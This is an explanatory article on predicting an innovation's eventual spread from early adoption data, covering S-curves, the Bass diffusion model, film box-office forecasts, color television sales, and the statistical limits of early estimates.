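# Predicting long-run success from early adoption: methods, limits and evidence

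## What is being predicted, and from what?

Forecasting from early adoption means using the record of the first buyers, readers or viewers of something new to estimate how far it will spread. A seed company wants to know how many farmers will eventually plant a new variety. A film studio wants to predict a film's total earnings from its first weekend, and a research funder wants to know which recent papers people will still cite in twenty years. Each forecast is based on an adoption trajectory, which is the count of adopters, sales, citations or views over time since launch.

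### The S-curve and its ceiling

The running total of a successful innovation usually traces a stretched S. Hybrid corn, which American farmers took up from the 1930s, is the classic case. The economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the record of each state and crop-reporting district, which reduced each area's history to three numbers: an origin (when adoption starts), a slope (how fast it goes) and a ceiling (where it stops). With N for the number of adopters so far, M for the ceiling, b for the slope and t₀ for the date of the midpoint, the curve is

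N(t) = M / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

and the number of new adopters per year is b × N × (1 − N/M). The N in that product makes growth speed up as adopters accumulate, while the bracket acts as a brake that tightens as they run out. Take a ceiling of 1,000 and a slope of 1. At 100 adopters the rate is 90 a year, at 500 it is 250, and at 900 it is back to 90. So the S-shaped total goes with a hump-shaped rate, which in the logistic case peaks exactly halfway up. The Bass model, the subject of the next section, adds people who adopt on their own account.

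The three numbers varied widely from place to place. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960), a slope of 1 means that hybrid seed took four years to go from 12% to 88% of corn acreage, and a slope of 0.5 means it took eight. Parts of Iowa reached 10% in 1936, but parts of Alabama did not until after 1948. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt stood near 100%, while the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota had levelled off at 30 to 60% because hybrid seed was unprofitable on poor land. Griliches warned that better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise the ceiling.

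The best-known explanation of why adoption follows an S-curve comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) drew together several hundred studies. He argued that people learn of an innovation through media and acquaintances, form an opinion of it, decide, try it, and then look for confirmation that they chose well. He sorted people by how readily they do this into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. An innovation spreads faster if it has a clear advantage over what it replaces, fits existing habits, is simple, is easy to try, and can be seen in use by others. Dearing, in *Diffusion of innovations*, attributes the steep middle of the S to opinion leaders who talk about the innovation and model it for others. The curve then flattens because few non-adopters remain.

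Griliches doubted that social factors mattered much for whole regions. Profit per farm accounted for most of the differences in slope and ceiling, and an attempt to explain differences between states with indexes of living standards failed. Griliches argued that personality and status might decide which farmer adopts first but tend to cancel out across a state. The social and economic explanations are hard to separate because poor farmers and poor corn land are mostly found in the same places. An early trajectory can also reflect limited supply. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good southern ones began to appear only in the mid-1940s, so for years slow adoption in the South was weak evidence about demand there.

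### Four different targets

"Will it succeed?" can mean at least four things: how large the final total will be, when the rate of adoption will peak, where the item will rank among its rivals, and whether people will still be using it later. A forecast can be accurate about one of these and inaccurate about another.

Films make the differences easy to see. Most earn the most on their opening weekend, so the date of the peak is easy to predict. The horror film "Obsession" was an exception. It opened at $17.2 million in May 2026, earned more than that on each of the next four weekends, and had made $215.8 million in North America after its sixth weekend (Fortune, 2026). A forecaster who assumed the usual early peak would also have got the total wrong.

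Predicting rank is also different from predicting totals. "Godzilla" and "Good Will Hunting" ended their American runs at $136.0 million and $138.3 million, so forecasts within 2% of each total could still have put them in the wrong order. Forecasts exactly ten times too low for every film would rank them all correctly. A cumulative total cannot show survival because it never falls, so someone who bought a gadget and stopped using it still counts as an adopter.

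Forecasters also choose between predicting an exact figure and predicting whether it will pass a threshold, such as 1,000 shares for a post. Thresholds are easier to predict. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2021) cites work in which predictions from four types of information were 84% accurate on a threshold question of this kind but poor on exact counts.

### Before launch and after

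An ex-ante prediction uses only what was known before launch. Peeking means forecasting the rest of a process after watching its beginning. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, insist on the distinction because the two support different claims. An ex-ante prediction ties success to properties that a maker could have changed, such as the cast or the release date. Peeking predicts later success from early success, so it doesn't help a maker produce the next one.

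In *Predicting movie grosses*, Simonoff and Sparrow (2000) compared forecasts made before and after the opening weekend for 311 films released in the United States in 1998. A model based on genre, age rating, star actors and summer release had an R² of 44.6%, meaning that it accounted for that share of the variation in outcomes. Its forecast for a single film could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction. Adding the opening weekend's gross and the number of screens raised R² to 96.6% for films that opened on more than ten screens and cut the typical error to a factor of about two. Star actors and age rating then added nothing to the forecast. For films that opened on ten screens or fewer, R² was 73.5% and errors reached about tenfold.

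Six of the films, with domestic grosses in millions of dollars, give an idea of how much changed over one weekend:

| Film | Actual total | Pre-release model | First-weekend model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving Private Ryan | 216.1 | 14.8 | 194.6 |
| There's Something About Mary | 176.5 | 1.9 | 56.2 |
| Good Will Hunting | 138.3 | 7.4 | 44.6 |
| Godzilla | 136.0 | 18.1 | 306.9 |
| Stepmom | 91.0 | 114.5 | 97.8 |
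| Hurlyburly | 1.8 | 18.6 | 1.4 |

Industry analysts have more information than genre and cast, but their pre-release forecasts can also be badly wrong. They first projected that "A Minecraft Movie" would open to $60 million, then about $100 million. CNN (2025) reported that it opened to $157 million.

Peeking at early results has practical uses. When "Drop Dead Gorgeous" opened poorly in 1999, its studio found that one narrow audience loved it, cancelled the national advertising and spent the money on that audience instead. But such decisions also make it harder to judge how well early results predict long-run success. Cinema owners often keep or drop a film based on its first weekend, so a weak opening helps to cause a short run as well as revealing a weak film.

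An early measurement captures only the part of a trajectory that has happened so far, which statisticians call right-censoring. The $215.8 million for "Obsession" is a censored figure, and so is the South's hybrid acreage in 1959, which was still rising towards a likely 70 to 80%. Treating censored totals as final makes recent items look like failures. Dropping unfinished items is no better, because it biases the sample towards those that ended quickly. Martin and colleagues, who studied links posted on Twitter in February 2015, dealt with the problem by counting retweets for a further month.

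### Why averages mislead

Most new things attract few adopters, and a few attract very many. Box-office revenue for the 1998 films ranged from $349 for "Biker Dreams" to $216 million for "Saving Private Ryan". Fewer than 3% of the tweets that Martin and colleagues followed reached ten retweets. In a Twitter dataset that Zhou and colleagues describe, 92.8% of tweets had ten retweets or fewer and about one in 900 had 1,000 or more. Part of the reason is cumulative advantage, in which a popular item gains exposure, which brings more adopters. A later section discusses how much this process lets chance affect success.

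With outcomes like these, the average is far from almost every individual result. If 99 videos get 10 views each and one gets 10,000, the average is about 110, eleven times what a typical video gets. Without the one hit, the average falls to 10, while the median is 10 in both cases.

Forecasters therefore often work with logarithms, so that a tenfold miss counts the same whether it is too high or too low. A forecast made this way describes the typical outcome rather than the average. Simonoff and Sparrow's pre-release model had a standard error of 0.982 on a base-10 log scale. If its errors follow a bell curve on that scale, the average gross of films with a given forecast is about 13 times the forecast, because rare hits raise the average. A studio that added up such forecasts over a year's releases would badly underestimate its income. Once the first weekend's gross is known, the standard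 error falls to 0.17 and, under the same assumption, the average is only about 8% above the forecast.

### Scoring a forecast

Percentage error, the simplest score, is the gap between forecast and outcome divided by the outcome. It treats misses unevenly, since a forecast can be at most 100% too low but can be too high by any amount. In the table, the first-weekend forecast for "Godzilla" is 126% too high and the one for "Good Will Hunting" is 68% too low, so "Godzilla" has the larger percentage error. But "Good Will Hunting" is the worse miss when measured as a ratio, because its forecast is too low by a factor of 3.1, while the "Godzilla" forecast is too high by a factor of 2.3. Forecasters can therefore improve their average percentage error by guessing low.

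R² compares the squared errors of the forecast with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

R² is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for guessing the average, and a bad model can score below 0 on new data. Martin and colleagues favour it because it has no units, which allows comparisons between, say, tweets and films. But a high R² can still go with large errors. The 96.6% for widely released films is on a log scale, and a film with a forecast of $100 million might end up anywhere from about $46 million to $219 million.

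A forecast that gives a range needs to be checked for coverage, which is how often the outcome falls inside the range. Simonoff and Sparrow applied their 1998 model to 24 films that went into wide release in early 1999, and 21 landed well within their intervals. A 95% interval should contain the outcome for about 23 of 24 films, and three or more misses would happen by chance roughly one time in eight. The direction of the misses is more informative than their number, because all three films earned more than forecast after opening on fewer than 650 screens and widening gradually, a release pattern that opening-weekend data cannot capture. The width of the interval also matters, since one running from a hundredth of the forecast to a hundred times the forecast would contain nearly every outcome but be too wide to be useful.

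These scores mean little unless they are compared with a simple baseline. On the Twitter data just mentioned, a model that always predicts "no more than ten retweets" is right 92.8% of the time. For films, an obvious baseline is the opening weekend's gross multiplied by four, since openings typically brought in a quarter of the domestic total in the 1990s. "A Minecraft Movie" took 38.4% of its $424 million in its first weekend, according to The Numbers' *A Minecraft Movie (2025)* page, so the rule would have given $651 million, which is 54% too high. For "The Greatest Showman" it would have given $35 million, while The Numbers' *The Greatest Showman (2017)* page lists $174 million. Both films are unusual and were picked because the rule fails on them. A more elaborate model is worth using only if it beats the rule across a whole slate of films.

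### Two traps

A close fit to past data is weak evidence of a good forecast. Suppose a product has sold 10, 19 and 35 thousand units in total by the end of its first three years. A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers, so one such curve passes exactly through all three points, and its ceiling is 268 thousand. Now change the last count by a thousand:

| Total after year 3 (thousands) | Fit to the three points | Ceiling M (thousands) |
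|---|---|---|
| 34 | perfect | 141 |
| 35 | perfect | 268 |
| 36 | perfect | 2,926 |
| 37 | none | no finite ceiling |

A 3% error in one figure can change the forecast tenfold, with no sign of a problem in the fit. This is because the term that slows growth, 1 − N/M, is still close to 1 early in a product's life, so the data contain almost no information about M. More data points help, but mostly once growth has visibly slowed.

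The remedy is an out-of-sample test, which checks a forecast against data the forecaster did not use to fit the model. Simonoff and Sparrow ran one on 24 films from 1999, whereas the 96.6% figure comes from films the model had already been fitted to. Martin and colleagues fitted their models to three weeks of tweets and tested them on the following week, where the best ex-ante R² was 0.48.

An out-of-sample test may not reveal the other problem, which is that a final total includes the early count. The two will therefore correlate even if the early count doesn't help predict what comes next. Suppose four papers have 0, 0, 10 and 10 early citations, and go on to gain 0, 10, 0 and 10 more. Early and later citations are uncorrelated, but a forecast of "early count plus five" has an R² of 0.5 on the totals of 0, 10, 10 and 20. That forecast amounts to predicting five later citations for every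 paper, so its R² on later citations alone is 0.

Some of the studies that Zhou and colleagues survey avoid this problem by scoring predictions only on the growth after the early count. The problem is greater when the early count makes up more of the final total. In their data, papers in American Physical Society journals averaged 4.56 citations after three years and 7.75 after twenty, so 59% of the total had arrived by the time the forecast began. The share was 48% after one hour for posts on the Chinese network Weibo, and 18% after one day for Twitter hashtags. An R² of 0.6 on the full total would therefore be a much greater achievement for the hashtags than for the papers.

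## How does the Bass model forecast sales from the first few years?

In a logistic model, a product with no adopters never gains any, so the curve cannot start from zero. The marketing scholar Frank Bass solved this by assuming that some people adopt whether or not anyone else has. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (the word order is a misprint), tested the idea on eleven products and made a long-range forecast for color television. Mahajan, Muller and Bass (1995), in *Diffusion of New Products*, call the resulting pattern an empirical generalization because it has recurred across many products and countries.

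### Deriving the curve

Let F(t) be the share of the ceiling M that a product has reached by time t, so that cumulative adopters equal M × F(t). Now consider the people who will adopt at some point but have not done so yet. Bass assumed that their chance of adopting at time t, expressed as a yearly rate, is

p + qF(t)

The constant p covers adoption that doesn't depend on earlier adopters, for instance after seeing an advertisement. The other term grows as more people adopt, and q measures how strongly people respond to those who already have the product. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, close to the averages for past products, the rate is 3% a year at launch and 22% once half of the eventual adopters have bought.

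Only the share 1 − F is still available to adopt, so adoption proceeds at the rate

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

To solve this, move everything involving F to one side and split the fraction in two:

[1/(1 − F) + q/(p + qF)] dF = (p + q) dt

Integrating from launch, when F = 0, gives

ln[(p + qF) / (p(1 − F))] = (p + q)t

and rearranging for F gives the adoption curve:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

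Sales peak where (1 − F)(p + qF) is largest. Multiplied out, that expression is p + (q − p)F − qF², a hump whose top lies at F = (q − p)/(2q). Putting this share back into the equations gives the date and height of the peak:

peak time = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

peak rate = M(p + q)² / (4q)

The Bass curve is smooth, but real purchases happen at irregular times. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the model by Niu (2002) in which the timing of each purchase is random. This version converges on the Bass curve as the number of potential adopters grows, so the random timing of individual purchases matters little in a mass market.

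### A worked example

Take a product with p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and a ceiling of 1,000,000. The formulas give the following adopters, rounded to the nearest hundred:

| Year | On their own account | Because others adopted | New adopters | Cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,500 | 6,300 | 35,800 | 35,800 |
| 2 | 28,200 | 21,100 | 49,300 | 85,100 |
| 3 | 26,500 | 38,900 | 65,400 | 150,500 |
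| 4 | 24,300 | 58,400 | 82,700 | 233,200 |
| 5 | 21,600 | 76,500 | 98,000 | 331,200 |
| 6 | 18,500 | 89,600 | 108,000 | 439,200 |
| 7 | 15,200 | 94,600 | 109,800 | 549,000 |
| 8 | 12,000 | 90,800 | 102,700 | 651,700 |

Sales peak after ln(12.67)/0.41 = 6.2 years, at a rate of about 111,000 a year. Independent adopters are most of the adopters in the first year, but only about 21% of the total over the product's life. Early forecasting is hard because the first year's sales mostly reflect p, while the height of the peak depends mostly on q and M.

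A larger p makes sales peak sooner. *The Bass Model* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, 2007) gives the example of a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a ceiling of 16 million. Its sales would peak after 2.8 years, at about 2.5 million a year. If p is larger than q, sales are highest at launch and fall from then on, a pattern the paper attributes to blockbuster films.

### Logistic and Gompertz curves

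Setting p to zero turns the Bass model back into the logistic curve. Setting q to zero removes imitation, and sales then decline steadily from the first day. The Gompertz curve, another common choice, has the form

N(t) = M × e^(−b × e^(−ct))

where b sets the starting level and c the speed. New adoptions per year are c × N × ln(M/N). This brake tightens earlier than the logistic one and more gradually, so the curve rises fast and then has a long tail.

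In practice, the logistic, Gompertz and Bass curves differ in what share of its ceiling a product has reached when sales peak. The share is 50% for the logistic curve and 37% for the Gompertz curve. For the Bass curve it is (q − p)/(2q), which is 46% in the example and never more than 50%. Suppose sales have just peaked with 460,000 adopters. The logistic curve would put the ceiling at 920,000, the Bass curve with the example's p and q at 1 million, and the Gompertz curve at 1.25 million. All three can fit the early data closely, so the choice of curve alone can change the forecast by a third.

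### Estimating p, q and M

In practice a forecaster has sales figures and has to work backwards to the three parameters. Multiplying the growth equation by M gives an equation for sales, with N for cumulative adopters:

sales = pM + (q − p)N − (q/M)N²

This is a quadratic in N, so ordinary regression can fit it. Bass's method regresses each year's sales on the cumulative total at the start of that year, N, and its square, which gives a constant a, a coefficient b on N and a coefficient c on N². The ceiling M is the positive solution of cM² + bM + a = 0, p is a/M and q is −cM.

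The method gives inaccurate estimates even with perfect data. Fitted to the first three years of the worked example, it gives a ceiling of about 745,000 instead of 1,000,000, with p at 0.048 and q at 0.45. The regression treats the number of adopters as fixed during each year, but people who buy in January influence people who buy in June. It therefore attributes all 35,800 first-year sales to p, although imitation produced 6,300 of them.

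Schmittlein and Mahajan (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for an Innovation Diffusion Model of New Product Acceptance*, dealt with this by using the curve to calculate the expected number of adopters in each interval, M × [F(t) − F(t − 1)]. They then chose the parameters that made the observed sales most probable. For eight innovations, their method fit the data and forecast one period ahead better than ordinary regression. It also gave approximate standard errors, showing how uncertain each parameter was.

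Srinivasan and Mason (1986), in *Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation of New Product Diffusion Models*, called this an important improvement but proposed fitting the curve by nonlinear least squares instead. In this method, a computer adjusts p, q and M to minimize the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted sales. On the noiseless example, it recovers the ceiling of 1,000,000. Estimates from real data are less reliable. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* documents that estimates of q tend to fall as later years of data are added, which the next section discusses.

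Lilien and his co-authors ask for at least four observations before fitting all three parameters. They recommend estimating M separately, for instance from a survey of purchase intentions, and using the sales record only for p and q. That seems sensible because early sales say little about M, though much of the forecast's uncertainty then comes from the survey. Before launch, forecasters can use p and q from similar products. But the available records mostly describe products that succeeded, and Lilien and his co-authors warn that forecasts based on them will be too favorable unless they also allow for the chance of failure.

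### Adding price and advertising

The basic model leaves out price and advertising, which is surprising for a tool that marketing departments use. Bass, Krishnan and Jain (1994), in *Why the Bass Model Fits without Decision Variables*, added them in what they called the generalized Bass model. It multiplies the chance of adopting by a factor x(t):

chance of adopting = (p + qF(t)) × x(t)

x(t) = 1 + α × (proportional change in price) + β × (proportional increase in advertising)

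Here α is negative because a price cut speeds adoption. A cut in advertising counts as zero. If α is −1.5 and the price falls by 10%, x is 1.15. The product in the worked example, which was gaining 74,000 adopters a year at the end of year three, would then gain 85,000 a year.

The formula also explains why the basic model fits well. If the price falls by the same percentage every year and advertising grows steadily, x is constant and multiplies p and q by the same number. Someone fitting the basic model then gets slightly larger values of p and q without noticing that price affected sales. The forecast goes wrong when the pattern changes, for instance when manufacturers start a price war.

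In the generalized Bass model, a price cut brings purchases forward but leaves the market ceiling, M, unchanged. This is a limitation because ceilings can rise, as Griliches warned. Other extensions let M depend on price.

### The eleven durables and color television

Bass reported that the model predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well for the eleven consumer durables. Since he applied it to historical data, the result mainly shows that one simple curve can describe how sales of different products rise and fall. The color television forecast was a harder test because much of the outcome was still unknown.

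Color television's early years were also a poor basis for any growth-curve forecast. According to Time's *Faded Rainbow*, the chairman of the manufacturer RCA predicted that up to 1.5 million color sets would be in use by mid-1956, but late that year there were at most 75,000. The Early Television Museum (1997) lists production of 90,000 sets in 1956, 85,000 in 1957 and 80,000 in 1958. Bass's regression on the data from 1954 to 1958 gives a ceiling of about 270,000 sets, slightly fewer than manufacturers had already made. By 1971 Americans had bought about 30 million, according to the US Tariff Commission's *Television Receivers and Certain Parts Thereof* (1971).

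Growth resumed in 1963 and 1964. LaPadula notes in *Color Television Market Penetration Dynamics* that prices began to fall at about the same time. A forecaster working in early 1966 might reasonably have treated 1963 as the real launch, which would have left three years of data.

Counts for those years differ a little. The museum lists 750,000 sets for 1963 and 1.5 million for 1964, and Time magazine reported in mid-1967 that 2.7 million had sold in 1965. Ward (1966), in *The Color Television Industry*, expected output of 4.5 to 4.7 million sets in 1966 and called this an 80% increase, which implies 2.5 or 2.6 million for 1965. The table below therefore shows the results of running Bass's regression twice, once on the higher figures and once on figures 7 to 10% lower. Neither result is Bass's published projection.

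In the industry column, the 1966 figure is an earlier estimate that Ward reports, and the 1967 figure is Ward's own projection. The 1968 figure comes from the trade magazine Mart (1968), which printed it in September, when most of the year was over. Recorded supply is the Tariff Commission's count of American production plus imports, which slightly understates imports. The last column shows the rise in the share of households with color television during the year, calculated from LaPadula's data.

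| Year | Regression on 0.75, 1.5 and 2.7 million | Regression on 0.70, 1.35 and 2.5 million | Industry expectation (millions) | Recorded supply (millions) | Rise in share of homes with color (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0–5.5 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 1967 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 6.5–7.0 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 1968 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 1969 | 0 | 3.8 | – | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| 1970 | 0 | 0.7 | – | 5.2 | 7.9 |

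The higher sales series produces the lower forecast, with a ceiling of 12.7 million sets, which the market passed in 1967. The lower series gives a ceiling of 26.2 million. The regression estimates the ceiling from how quickly growth is slowing. In the higher series, sales doubled in 1964 but grew by only 80% in 1965, while growth in the lower series barely slowed. Adding the 4.7 million sets that Time reported for 1966 to the higher series raises its ceiling to 35 million and its forecast for 1968 from 0.7 to 8.7 million.

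With the lower inputs, the model's forecasts for 1966 to 1968 are within about 16% of recorded supply, and its peak of 6.6 million sets in 1968 is close to the recorded high of 6.1 million in 1969. Its forecast for 1967 was also closer than the industry's. Manufacturers had expected to sell more than 7 million sets that year, but by mid-1967 they had cut their estimates by a million and had 1.3 million unsold sets, as Time reported. According to Time's *The Spread of Color*, the television network NBC expected color to reach 28% of homes by the end of the year, up from 16%, but LaPadula's figure for the start of 1968 is 22.8%.

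But the forecast's success at the peak was partly luck. The decline in 1970 was temporary, and supply in the first half of 1971 was 48% higher than a year earlier. At the end of 1970, the forecast would have seemed to have found the peak almost exactly, but six months later it would have looked much too pessimistic.

### Replacement and second sets

The Bass model covers only first purchases, but factory sales figures include every television sold. A household that replaces a broken set or buys another for the bedroom adds to sales without adding an adopter. When sales stay high despite a forecast collapse, repeat buying is the obvious explanation.

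It is only a small part of the explanation for color television before 1971. One percent of American households was then roughly 600,000 homes, so the 36-point rise from the start of 1966 to the start of 1971 means that about 22 million more homes had color television. Recorded supply over those five years was 28 million sets. The other 6 million include second sets, replacements, sets for businesses and schools, and unsold stock. The Tariff Commission found that over 40% of homes with television had two or more sets, but that figure includes black-and-white sets.

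First purchases also held up in 1970, even though total supply fell by 15%. The share of homes with a color set rose by 7.9 points that year, the largest gain in the table. So the better of the two regressions failed in 1969 and 1970 mainly because its ceiling was too low. The ceiling was about 27 million sets, including those made before 1963. By early 1971, roughly that many homes already had a color set, and more than half of households still did not.

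Repeat buying mattered far more later on. Reynolds (1980), reporting for the US International Trade Commission, counted 2.7 million color sets made in American factories in the second quarter of 1980 and about 63,000 fewer in the first. The factories made more sets in those six months than the entire supply of 1970, including imports. At that pace, they would have needed about three years to supply every household that lacked color in 1971. Most of the 1980 sets must therefore have gone to newly formed households or to homes that already had a color set, and a curve of first purchases leaves out those repeat sales.

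Later models separate first-time purchases from repeat purchases. Langrené and colleagues describe one by Norton and Bass (1987) that covers successive generations of a product and repeat purchases, and a refinement by Bass and Bass (2001) that tracks first-time and repeat sales separately. These models need more data, but a product has few repeat purchases early in its life.

Color television also raises doubts about what q measures. LaPadula modeled ownership from the share of network programs in color, the price of the cheapest set and household incomes, without including imitation. With three adjustable parameters, the model matched ownership to within about 30% from 1955 to 1971, a period when ownership rose from about 0.01% of households to 45%. LaPadula also tried adding the influence of neighbors and other refinements, but found that they improved the model too little to justify the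 extra parameters.

That does not rule out imitation, since more owners also gave networks a reason to broadcast in color. But falling prices and better programs can produce the same accelerating sales as word of mouth, and a Bass regression will include their effect in q. This can make a forecast wrong when prices stop falling or programs stop improving. LaPadula noted that growth had recently slowed as color programming reached saturation, when more than half of households had still not bought a set.

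## How accurate are Bass forecasts made before sales peak?

Before sales peak, the Bass model's forecast of the final total is usually unreliable, because products with very different ceilings can start out almost identically. The table compares two logistic curves that both start at 1 and grow at a rate of 0.7 a year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. The last column adds a curve that grows slightly more slowly.

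| Year | Ceiling 100, rate 0.70 | Ceiling 1,000, rate 0.70 | Ceiling 1,000, rate 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| 4 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| 6 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 55.9 |
| 8 | 73.2 | 213.0 | 187.4 |

After three years the first two curves differ by 6%. Sources differ by more than that on early sales of color televisions. In practice a forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate as well as the ceiling, which makes the problem worse. The curve in the last column has ten times the ceiling of the first, but the two match to one decimal place for three years. At year four, 60% of the way to the first curve's peak, they differ by only 5%.

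Statisticians call a problem like this ill-conditioned. Quite different parameter values fit the data almost equally well, so a small error in the data can cause a large error in the estimates. Here a slightly lower growth rate compensates for a much higher ceiling. The Bass model's extra parameter, p, allows more trade-offs of this kind.

### The minimum amount of data

*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many buyers a forecaster must observe before they can estimate M, the number of potential buyers, from the data. In a rough version of the argument, after N purchases a share N/M of the potential buyers have already bought, which slows sales by that share. But people buy at irregular times, so the measured pace of sales is uncertain by a share of about 1/√N. The slowdown is detectable only when N/M is larger than 1/√N, which means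 that N must exceed M^(2/3).

For a ceiling of 1 million, that is 10,000 buyers, at which point the slowdown and the noise are both 1%. This is a bare minimum. The paper's formula implies that, at that point, any method whose errors average zero has a standard error of at least 170% of the ceiling, even if the forecaster knows q. Reducing the standard error to 20% of the ceiling takes about 42,000 buyers.

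If nearly everyone adopts by imitation, the number of buyers at first grows by the same factor each year. At that rate, going from one buyer to 10,000 takes about two-thirds as long as going from one to a million. Baek and colleagues conclude that nobody can learn how many people will eventually buy such a product until at least two-thirds of the time to its sales peak has passed.

The wait is shorter when many people adopt without being influenced by earlier buyers. A product with p = 0.03, q = 0.38 and a ceiling of 1 million would have 10,000 buyers after about four months. But the calculation accounts only for random timing in individual purchases. Price cuts, recessions and advertising campaigns also affect sales, and their effects don't average out as the number of buyers grows. For a mass-market product, they are probably a larger obstacle to accurate forecasts than random timing is.

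Baek and colleagues checked the theory on weekly counts of Amazon reviews, a stand-in for purchases. Errors in the estimated ceiling shrank about as fast as the theory predicts. They also fitted a closely related epidemic model to American records of patient visits for flu-like illness. About half of the forecasts made two-thirds of the way to the peak were off by more than 50% on the peak's height, as were about 40% of those made at the peak.

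### Estimates that move as data arrive

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as they added later observations. On average, when observed adoption rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%, q fell by about 10% and p rose by about 15%. If those averages held while the number of adopters doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 40% and q would fall by more than half. They noted that in many studies the estimated ceiling was close to the number of adopters already counted. A forecaster who fits the model early is therefore likely to conclude that the market is nearly full.

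A wrong model could cause this drift. If the population grows or prices fall, the true ceiling may rise while the model assumes a fixed one. To test whether estimates drift even when the model is right, Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated sales from Bass curves and added random noise. The estimates drifted by about the same amounts as for the real innovations. In conditions typical of marketing data, nonlinear least squares could underestimate M and p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. The size of the bias depended on the noise in the data, the number of observations and how far adoption was from its ceiling.

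Ill-conditioning explains why a little noise matters so much, but not why the estimated ceiling tends to be too low. One likely reason is that forecasters tend to discard absurd estimates and keep believable ones. In the earlier example with three years of sales, a last count slightly too low gave a believable ceiling, while one slightly too high gave an enormous ceiling or none at all.

An error in the ceiling causes a larger percentage error in the forecast of remaining sales. After five years, the product with a ceiling of 1 million has 331,200 adopters and 668,800 still to come. A forecaster who sets the ceiling 20% too low, at 800,000, expects only 468,800 more adopters, which is 30% too few.

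The estimated ceiling sometimes drifts downwards instead. Bemmaor and Lee (2001), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, also refitted the Bass model to twelve data sets, and the ceiling fell for several of them. They attributed the direction of the drift to the shape of the sales curve, which can be more skewed than the Bass curve allows. The table shows the estimates from the shortest and longest records for five of the innovations. Times are in years, except for CT scanners (half-years) and the antibiotic tetracycline (months).

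| Innovation | Observations | Estimated ceiling (% of market) | Estimated q | Estimated time of peak | Actual time of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scanners | 11 → 18 | 29.5 → 40.9 | 0.622 → 0.367 | 8.8 → 9.8 | 9 |
| Clothes dryers | 25 → 29 | 22.9 → 27.8 | 0.430 → 0.345 | 21.1 → 22.5 | 21 |
| Ultrasound | 11 → 14 | 100 → 80.1 | 0.504 → 0.621 | 10.6 → 9.9 | 10.5 |
| Air conditioners | 32 → 35 | 28.6 → 22.5 | 0.274 → 0.370 | 31.5 → 29.8 | 31 |
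| Tetracycline | 10 → 17 | 77.7 → 87.6 | 0.323 → 0.207 | 3.7 → 3.2 | 7 |

Sales of all five innovations had already peaked by the end of the shortest record. Even so, the estimated ceiling for CT scanners later rose by 39%, and the one for air conditioners fell by 21% in three years.

### Would a better model help?

A more flexible curve seems an obvious remedy. Bemmaor and Lee tried one that allows people to differ in their readiness to buy:

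F(t) = (1 − e^(−bt)) / (1 + βe^(−bt))^α

When α is 1, the flexible model is the Bass curve, with b equal to p + q and β equal to q/p. Other values of α change how far the sales curve leans to one side. Adding α reduced the average error on the data used for fitting by 27%. The flexible model's forecasts for one period ahead were only 8% better than the Bass model's, and its forecasts for three periods ahead were 17% worse.

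Only nine of the twelve data sets were long enough for the three-period test, and the flexible model was more accurate on six of them. One series, on hybrid corn, was the main reason its average error was higher: its error there was about five times the Bass model's. So the flexible model was usually somewhat better but occasionally far worse, and a forecaster couldn't tell in advance which it would be.

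Estimates also drifted more as data arrived when Van den Bulte and Lilien added free parameters to models of six innovations. Bemmaor and Lee found that this could happen even with simulated data for which the more flexible model was correct. Early data contain too little information to determine three parameters, and adding a fourth leaves less information for each.

Forecasters can also replace imitation with something they can observe. Golder and Tellis, in *Beyond diffusion* (1998), proposed a simple model of consumer durable sales based on whether people can afford the products. It fit past sales slightly less well than the Bass model, but its parameters were more stable and its forecasts were better. This is consistent with LaPadula's account of color television, which relies on prices and incomes rather than imitation. However, forecasting sales this way also requires forecasting prices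 and incomes.

Data on individual buyers can help too. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared five models on later quarters of data that were not used to fit them. The Bass model, which used only total adoptions, missed by 47% on average because adoption was at an early stage and had not yet formed an S-curve. The best model, in which each household chooses between buying now and waiting, missed by 16%. But a model in which households ignored the future missed by 43%, so individual data were not enough without a good model of how people decide.

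### The case for the Bass model

The Bass model fits well once sales have peaked, as it did for the eleven durables that Bass studied. That fit supports using the model to describe a market or plan its later years, although most of the products in such studies succeeded.

A stronger defense is that forecasters can follow the advice of Lilien and his co-authors and estimate the ceiling separately. Gatignon, Eliashberg and Robertson (1989) did this in *Modeling Multinational Diffusion Patterns* when they modeled how p and q vary between countries. Estimating the ceiling separately could make early forecasts more accurate. When Baek and colleagues supplied the ceiling for the flu data, almost 90% of forecasts made two-thirds of the way to the peak were within 50% of the outcome. But they took that ceiling from the complete season's data, which no forecaster has in advance.

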